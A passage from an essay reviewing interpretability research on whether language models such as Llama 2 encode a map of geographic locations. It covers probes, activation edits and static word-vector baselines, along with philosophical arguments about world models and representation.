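Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, avoided that problem by using the model's own answers. They asked Llama 2 for numeric properties of well-known entities, such as longitude, latitude or population, and looked for directions in the activations that predicted the number the model gave. They then edited the activations of 100 new entities along these directions at 80 strengths, and measured how consistently the stated number rose with the strength of the edit.

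In Llama-2-13B, the rank correlation between the edits and the stated values was 0.55 for longitude, compared with 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation. The edits therefore influenced the stated longitude, but less reliably than they influenced most other properties.

The edits also changed properties they were not meant to change. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions, especially in the smaller model, may encode a general scale from small to large numbers. An edit could then raise a stated longitude by making the model favor bigger numbers. Some of the unintended changes are expected, however, because properties such as birth year and death year should move together.

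El-Shangiti and colleagues used the same kind of regression, partial least squares, to edit Llama-3-8B's activations while the model compared the latitudes of two places. They added the main latitude direction to the activation for the second place and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed. For birth and death years, this kind of edit changed clearly more answers than adding a random vector did. The difference was smaller for latitude, and they concede that the direction may not matter for this property. They also counted every changed answer, whether or not the change was consistent with moving the second place north or south.

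A country list could explain successful edits in both studies. If each activation aᵢ contained only a feature for the place's country, the first direction found by partial least squares would be proportional to

Σ (yᵢ − ȳ) aᵢ = Σ n꜀ (ȳ꜀ − ȳ) f꜀

Here yᵢ is the latitude or longitude of place i, ȳ is the average of yᵢ over all places, f꜀ is the direction for country c, n꜀ is the number of places in that country, and ȳ꜀ is the average of yᵢ over those places. For longitude, moving along this direction would strengthen the features of eastern countries and weaken those of western ones. The stated longitude could then rise even if the model had no scale for longitude. Neither study compares its edits with edits along country directions.

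### Changing latitude without changing the country

The closest thing to a country control comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity and leave its others alone. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The researchers took part of Llama-2-7B's activation for one city and put it into the activation for another:

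a′ = (I − WᵀW) a(Paris) + WᵀW a(Tokyo)

The rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to swap. If that subspace held only latitude, replacing Paris's values in it with Tokyo's should make the model output Tokyo's latitude for Paris but still place Paris in France.

The directions came from several methods. One trains a linear probe to predict the attribute and swaps the directions the probe uses. Another, DAS, trains the directions so that swapping them changes the answer as intended. A third, MDAS, also trains them to preserve the answers about other attributes. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of answers that changed to the second city's value, and the second is the percentage of answers about other attributes that stayed correct. The test cities were not in the training set.

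| Method | Latitude | Longitude | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.2 / 58.1 | 54.0 / 38.2 | 55.8 / 38.2 |
| DAS | 63.2 / 52.7 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 83.8 / 30.1 |
| MDAS | 47.6 / 91.4 | 46.0 / 93.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 |

Swapping the probe's directions changed the latitude about as often as MDAS did, but it also changed or spoiled 42% of the answers about other attributes. A successful edit along a probe's directions is therefore poor evidence that the probe has isolated latitude.

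MDAS does much better. After its latitude edits, the model gave the new latitude almost half the time and kept 91% of the other answers, which would be very hard to achieve if the model worked out latitude only from the country. The reverse edit supports this, because changing the country often left the stated coordinates unchanged. When MDAS changed the country, 82.7% of the answers about the five other attributes stayed correct on average. Even if every answer about continent, language and time zone stayed correct, the answers about latitude and longitude must have stayed correct at least 57% of the time on average.

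Huang and colleagues had difficulty separating latitude from longitude with every supervised method they tried. The 91% can obscure this because it is an average over five attributes. If the other four attributes were preserved perfectly, longitude would have stayed correct only 57% of the time.

The result holds under the country control, but it doesn't show that the model uses the map that the coordinate probe decodes. Huang and colleagues trained the MDAS directions on the model's answers, and often needed hundreds of directions or more for the best results. They also selected cities and prompts for which Llama-2-7B usually answered correctly. The model might store a well-known city's latitude as a separate fact and use it to state the number but not to judge distances or directions.

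### Later models and the missing control

Later work has mostly moved away from coordinates. *MIB* (2025) and *SAEBench* (2025) reuse the *RAVEL* cities to compare interpretability methods, but test only country, continent and language. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steers spatial answers, but about where objects are relative to each other. Its edits succeeded in 446 of 600 cases, including all 100 for "above" but only 5 of 100 for "behind". No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to edit latitude or longitude in a newer model and measure how its geographic answers change.

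None of the studies of geographic location compares its edits with edits along a direction derived from static vectors. Researchers could construct such a direction with the regression that Barenholtz used to predict activations from static vectors. If v is the weight vector of a latitude probe trained on static vectors, and B is the regression's weight matrix, then vB is the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Scaling vB to the length of the edit from the probe trained on the model's activations would make the two edits comparable.

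The most informative questions would compare places in the same country, such as whether Bergen is farther north than Trondheim. Bergen is about three degrees farther south, so an edit that moved it five degrees north should change the answer to yes, while the model should still say that Bergen is in Norway. Strengthening the feature for Norway should not change the answer, because both cities share that feature. The edit could use the probe that Barenholtz fitted after removing country membership, which ordered places within countries much better than the original probe.

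Researchers would need a model that reliably answers questions about location before any edit, which Llama-3-8B does not. They could then apply edits of equal length along the within-country direction, the static direction, a country direction and random directions, and count only the answers that change as expected. If the within-country edit worked and the static edit did not, the model would be using location information that a linear reading of static vectors does not supply. If both worked equally well, the experiment would show that the model uses its location information, but not that this information goes beyond word associations.

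## What accuracy beyond the baselines would show

Probes on Llama-2-7B's activations locate places more accurately than regressions on spelling, token embeddings or static vectors. Researchers rarely dispute these measurements but disagree about what the extra accuracy shows, partly because they use "surface statistics" and "world model" differently. No one appears to have published a reply to Barenholtz's comparisons, and several of the other positions predate them.

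### Surface statistics and world models

Gurnee and Tegmark contrast two hypotheses. The first is that a language model learns a vast number of correlations but no coherent model of the process that produced its training text. The second is that it compresses the text by learning a compact model of that process, which they call a world model.

Calling a model's information "surface statistics" can mean that the information is only about words, that it is a long list of separate facts, or that it consists of fixed associations that ignore context. Static vectors are fixed associations, but they are hardly a long list of separate facts, because they compress billions of word counts into a few hundred numbers per word.

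Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a well-known thought experiment to illustrate the idea that a model trained on text can only know about words. The philosopher Iwan Williams recounts it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually replies well enough to pass for one of the islanders. It has no way to connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, so Bender and Koller argue that it does not know what the word means.

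The term "world model" is just as flexible. In reinforcement learning, it often means a system that predicts the effects of actions, which a map of locations does not do.

### An ingredient of a world model

Gurnee and Tegmark claim that Llama 2's representations of coordinates are accurate, linear and unified, meaning that one probe works for cities, lakes and buildings. They call such representations basic ingredients of a world model. They conjecture, but do not claim to show, that these representations underlie a fuller causal model used for inference and prediction.

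Static word vectors have much the same properties as Llama's activations, but in a weaker form. A linear probe can read coordinates from GloVe vectors, and it works on new names of many kinds. If these properties are evidence that Llama has an ingredient of a world model, they are also evidence that GloVe has one, even though GloVe cannot process a sentence.

Gurnee and Tegmark partly answer this. They dismissed earlier work on word vectors because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz tested static vectors on tens of thousands of places, which removes the objection about size, but they are still much less accurate than Llama. Gurnee and Tegmark also argue that a probe gives an approximate upper limit on how well a model represents location, while the model's best single neuron gives a lower limit, since no one trained the neuron to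 predict coordinates. But they chose neurons that resembled the probe, and a neuron that responds to a region could pass this test.

They could also accept that GloVe has a less precise version of the same ingredient. They could then keep their claim about ingredients, but they could no longer use decoded coordinates as evidence against "superficial statistics".

### Richer associations

Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even on new places, cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He does not claim that language models lack world models. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so he would expect richer associations to sort places into countries more accurately, and he finds most of Llama's lead there. He asks researchers to report the size of a model's advantage over static vectors and whether that advantage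 is a finer version of the same sorting or a different type of structure.

This account doesn't limit how rich the "richer associations" can be. Everything a language model learns from text comes from patterns in how words occur together, so a rich enough set of associations could explain any score. Since the account fits both a small lead over the baselines and a large one, either result is little evidence for it.

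Barenholtz partly answers this by naming results that could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could test items whose described location conflicts with what their names and neighbours suggest, leave whole groups out of the probe's training, or study effects on the model's behaviour. His account is therefore testable, but a higher R² on a random split would not test it.

His view that the remainder is mostly finer sorting is less well supported. Llama's activations also contain order within countries, the kind of structure he says a map should support, and static vectors only partly account for it. He points out that this order adds little accuracy, but on this list it would add little even if the map were perfect.

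### The gain over a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, in its discussion of part-of-speech probes, that the important measure is the trained model's gain over a random network, because a comparison with guessing mixes what the model computes with what its input already contains. It applies the same reasoning to coordinates and concludes that Pythia-160M learns to encode spatial information beyond what its embeddings contain.

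The paper's own list of common errors includes a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, such as treating a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it. This applies here because a gain in R² is still only a difference in how decodable location is. The comparison also treats the trained embeddings as part of the input, although training put geographic information into them. Someone who wants to know what the whole model learned would not want to subtract it.

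One defense of the paper's control is that different controls test different things, and researchers should say which they are testing. This control tests whether trained blocks make location easier to read than random blocks do, which is a clear question even if the answer provides little evidence about maps.

Its more general argument is a reason to interpret all coordinate probes cautiously. The paper calls an explanation non-identifiable if the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. In its example network, two internal nodes each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. The network's normal behaviour is consistent with it relying on the first node, the second, or both. Only the last explanation also predicts what happens when an experimenter sets each node separately.

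Coordinate probes have a similar problem, because a list of countries and a true map can give nearly the same predictions on a random split. Leaving out countries, rearranging them or editing the activations would rule out some explanations that accuracy alone cannot.

### Real geometry made from text

Karkada and colleagues trace the geometry of these representations to patterns in text. They still write that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding", for example by arranging colours in a wheel, and that representations matter because models exploit their geometry. On this account, the geometry reflects both text statistics and the structure of the world, because the statistics take the shape of a map when people write about places that are near or far from one another.

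Williams raises a problem for this kind of view. A model's activations might match the world only because they match a structure in language that itself matches the world. If the linguistic structure explains the model's success, the match with the world is a by-product. Karkada and colleagues' theory comes close to describing such a case, since vectors reflect co-occurrence, which reflects distance.

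Their theory also suggests a response, because it treats location as a hidden variable that affects thousands of words at once. Vectors that summarize those words therefore have to track the variable itself and not just particular pairs of names. But the hidden variable might only resemble location, as membership of a cultural region does.

Overseas territories could help separate geographic location from cultural association. Réunion is an island near Madagascar, but it is part of France and shares its language, currency and institutions. Researchers could train a probe without overseas territories and then check whether it places them near their true neighbours or shifts them towards the countries that govern them. A large shift would suggest that the activations mainly track cultural associations.

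### A correlation is not a map

Marcus argues that a correlation with location is not a semantic model, so decoding location from a language model's activations does not show that it has one. This objection would apply even if a probe had an R² of 1. He also doubted that large language models did any better than older techniques, but they clearly do on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places.

He argues partly from the North American cities that the original paper's map places in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake no sensible person would make. But those points are the probe's predictions, not the model's answers. Suppose "Boston" is ambiguous in the input, and the model's activation is halfway between its usual activations for the city in Massachusetts, at 71° west, and the town in Lincolnshire, at 0°. A linear probe will then predict about 36° west, in the middle of the ocean, even though the model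 might answer correctly that neither Boston is there.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposes a better test, which is to take a city that the probe misplaces and ask the model how far it is from a city that the probe locates correctly. If the model calculates distances from the decoded positions, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount. Davis bet at very long odds that it would not be. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz ran this test.

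A correct answer would be harder to interpret than Davis suggests. It would mean that the model does not rely on the decoded position for that question, but the model might have a better map that the probe decodes poorly, or it might have memorized the distance. Asking about obscure pairs of cities would make memorization less likely.

### Conditions for having a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to replace such disputes with testable conditions. They do not require a model to predict the effects of actions. They also do not treat good performance as enough to establish a world model, because a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of moves without having a model of the game.

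Their definition describes a chain of steps. For coordinates, it runs from a place w to its name in text, x = α(w), then to the activation z = f₁(x), and finally to the model's output y = f₂(z). Let φ(w) be the place's true coordinates and g the probe. The activations contain a world model if g is a simple function, such as a linear one, and

g(f₁(α(w))) ≈ φ(w)

Further conditions exclude cases where this is a trivial consequence of the data or the task, or where the model ignores the information.

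| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function h of the input gives h(x) = g(f₁(x)) |
| Emergent | No equally simple function h of the output gives h(f₂(z)) = g(z) |
| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on g(z) in a predictable way |
| Causally complete | The whole output depends only on g(z) |
| Local | The model works only for some situations or inputs |

Llama-2-7B approximately meets the basic definition, since its probe is linear and explains 88% of the variance. Li and colleagues accept approximations and say that a network may combine a world model with cruder rules. They think it reasonable to count even results that are well above chance but far from perfect, so GloVe's coordinates may qualify too.

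Whether Llama's map is learned depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the name, the map roughly qualifies as learned, because neither letter counts nor averaged token embeddings come close to Llama's score. But Li and colleagues discuss a network whose input is co-occurrence vectors. Those vectors would already contain a rough linear map, so finding one inside the network would not mean the network had learned it. They cite Gurnee and Tegmark's result as a case where more work is needed to show that the model learned its map.

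That caution is reasonable, but Llama must have learned any co-occurrence information it has from its training text and stored it in its weights, since the input "Timbuktu" does not come with a table of co-occurrences. Co-occurrence is therefore better treated as a competing explanation of what Llama learned than as part of its input.

Li and colleagues also suggest comparing the network with a random function when the input and the activations differ greatly in size. The closest test to this, on Pythia-160M, kept the trained embeddings, so it is only partly a comparison with a random function.

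The emergence condition is meant to exclude properties that the task directly requires. Predicting the next word rarely requires coordinates, so Llama's map seems to fit that purpose. But the map probably fails the condition if it is read literally. Llama 2 computes a score for each of 32,000 possible next tokens as a linear function of its rescaled final activation, which has only 4,096 numbers in the smallest model. Unless the output weights are unusually redundant, a linear function of the scores can recover that activation. Since coordinate probes' accuracy levels off in the later layers, a linear probe on the scores would probably also predict location well. Counting only the most likely next token as the output would avoid this problem.

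The causal condition remains unproven for the coordinates that the usual probes decode. Researchers have changed the latitude that Llama-2-7B states for a city while mostly preserving the city's other attributes, but they used directions trained for that purpose. The coordinates cannot be causally complete, because the model would then have to continue a sentence about the Louvre the same way as one about a nearby railway station.

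Li and colleagues suspect that we can hope to find only local world models in a general-purpose system. Llama's map, for example, might apply only to well-known places or to prompts where the name is clear. Gurnee and Tegmark found that random words before a name reduce accuracy, which fits this idea, but the words might instead make the place harder to recognize.

### Whether static vectors already contain a map

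Barenholtz classifies static vectors as "superficial statistics" in Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast. Karkada and colleagues give reason to doubt that classification, because they find an orderly geometry in word vectors that remains even after they delete the direct co-occurrences between months.

A model that only matches the accuracy of static vectors gives no evidence of a map if those vectors are just a list of associations. If they already contain a learned map, matching them is not evidence against the model having one too, and Llama's higher accuracy measures how much better its map is.

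Testing probes on maps with the countries rearranged would help settle whether static vectors are a map or a list. If a probe with few dimensions learns the true map much more accurately than the rearranged ones, that would be evidence for a map, whereas similar accuracy on both would be evidence for a list. Deleting the co-occurrences between places would add to the evidence, since a map that survived could not depend on which places text mentions together.

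### When better becomes different

A smaller error does not necessarily mean there is a new kind of structure. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, adding components to a word vector gradually sharpens the map, even though the longer vector still contains only co-occurrence information. Llama's lower median error could have a similar explanation.

Barenholtz's results on historical figures give some reason to expect more than this. On a random split, entity vectors predict the year of death almost as well as Llama-2-7B, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.82. When he leaves out whole periods, R² falls to 0.19 for Llama and −0.27 for the entity vectors. Only 63% of the figures have entity vectors, so the last two scores may not cover the same people. Even so, two inputs with similar scores on a random split can differ in how well they generalize to an unfamiliar period. He finds no comparable success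 for places when he leaves out whole continents.

A cleaner test would vary only word order. A researcher could invent a village called Zarvik and give a model one of two sentences: "Bergen is 300 kilometres north of Zarvik" or "Zarvik is 300 kilometres north of Bergen". Both contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical, and any probe on those vectors must predict the same point for both. The village's latitude should differ by about 5.4 degrees between the two sentences. The researcher could repeat the name "Zarvik" after each sentence and apply a probe trained on real places to the model's activation at that repeated name.

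If the predicted latitude moved by roughly the right amount across many cities and distances, someone who attributes Llama's lead to finer sorting should accept that the model also combines locations with spatial relations. Someone who believes Llama has a usable map should become less confident if the predictions hardly moved.

Small networks trained on artificial data show how learning from relations could work. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks first train on geometric tasks that use the positions of 5,075 real cities. This stage leaves out 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which the researchers reserve for later tests. Each city's name is a random number, so its spelling gives no clue to its location. A later study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), uses the same kind of data, including statements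 of the distance between two numbered cities, and never gives the network a city's coordinates.

If the pairs of cities are chosen without regard to distance, counting which cities occur together would reveal almost nothing about where they are, so the network would have to use the stated distances. A map learned this way would differ in kind from one based on simple co-occurrence. But ordinary text states few distances between cities and contains many cultural clues, so the experiments cannot show how Llama learned its coordinates.

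### Working out which place a name means

Barenholtz attributes much of Llama's lead to identifying the right place. His best evidence is a comparison of two kinds of Wikipedia2Vec vector trained on the same text. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name gives an R² of 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. Using the vector for the identified place instead closes a little more than half of the gap to Llama.

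If surface processing means fixed associations, then identifying the place a name refers to is not surface processing, because the model has to combine the pieces of the name in context. Under Li and colleagues' conditions, that work would count as part of what the network learned. But a model could identify places without a map. It could learn that "Iowa's Dallas County" is a different entity from Dallas in Texas in the same way that it learns to tell two singers apart.

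Accuracy beyond the baselines could help show whether models use location to identify places. England has a Newport in Shropshire and another on the Isle of Wight. A prompt could mention Newport together with a small village near one of them, chosen because the training text never mentions the two places together. If the activation for "Newport" moved towards the Newport nearer the village, and static vectors could not make the same choice, the model would appear to use location to identify the town. That would be good reason to reject the view that it only recognises names. If the model succeeded only where static vectors also did, there would be little reason to treat identification as evidence of a map.

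### Whether a representation has to be used

Philosophers disagree about whether carrying information is enough for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. On such theories, probes provide directly relevant evidence about whether they do.

This standard is easy to meet. If coordinates and probe errors followed normal distributions, an R² of 0.5 would correspond to half a bit of information about a coordinate, and an R² of 0.88 to about 1.5 bits. Static vectors such as GloVe's would differ from Llama only in how much information they carry, so anyone who concludes on this basis that Llama represents location should conclude the same about GloVe.

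Williams defends a stricter view, that structural correspondences are easy to find and count as representations only if a system exploits them in a way that explains its success at some task. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, whose connections mirror the layout of its surroundings and may help it plan routes. Gurnee and Tegmark probed existing models, though Williams mistakenly says they trained their models on text about locations. Their decoding results therefore come from ordinary training, but they don't include success at a geographic task.

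In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, but does not claim that all are necessary: (1) the internal state carries information about a feature, (2) the system can exploit that information, (3) exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and (4) the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets condition 2 if its owner can navigate by it, but not if they can only use it to mop up milk.

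Yetman does not require the behaviour to be successful. Someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, and the map explains why. On this account, a model that consistently reversed north and south could still represent latitude, whereas Williams would look for success. Llama-3-8B is close to guessing when it compares latitudes, so it neither succeeds nor fails reliably on that task.

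A recent experiment illustrates that a direction can decode a property accurately but have little effect on a model's answers. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studied how the authority of a source in the prompt affects those answers. With ordinary prompts, authority changed a measure of the model's choices by 0.45 to 0.49. A direction fitted on facts about states identified authority almost perfectly for facts about countries, and the reverse also worked. But transferring these directions between the two domains changed the measure by less than 0.04 in every layer.

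The two-node example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why researchers should interpret such negative results carefully. If a model stores location in two places and either is enough, removing one will not change its answers. Researchers would have to edit both before concluding that the model does not use it.

For anyone who thinks a model represents location only if it uses the decoded coordinates, the most persuasive result would be an edit that moves a place within its country and changes the model's answers about direction and distance as expected, while the model still assigns the place to the same country. If such edits repeatedly fail in a model that answers these questions well, even when possible backup copies of the coordinates are edited too, that should count against the claim that the model uses the decoded map. Neither result should change the mind of someone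 who thinks carrying the information is enough, because they and their critics disagree about what "represent" means, not about how the model works.
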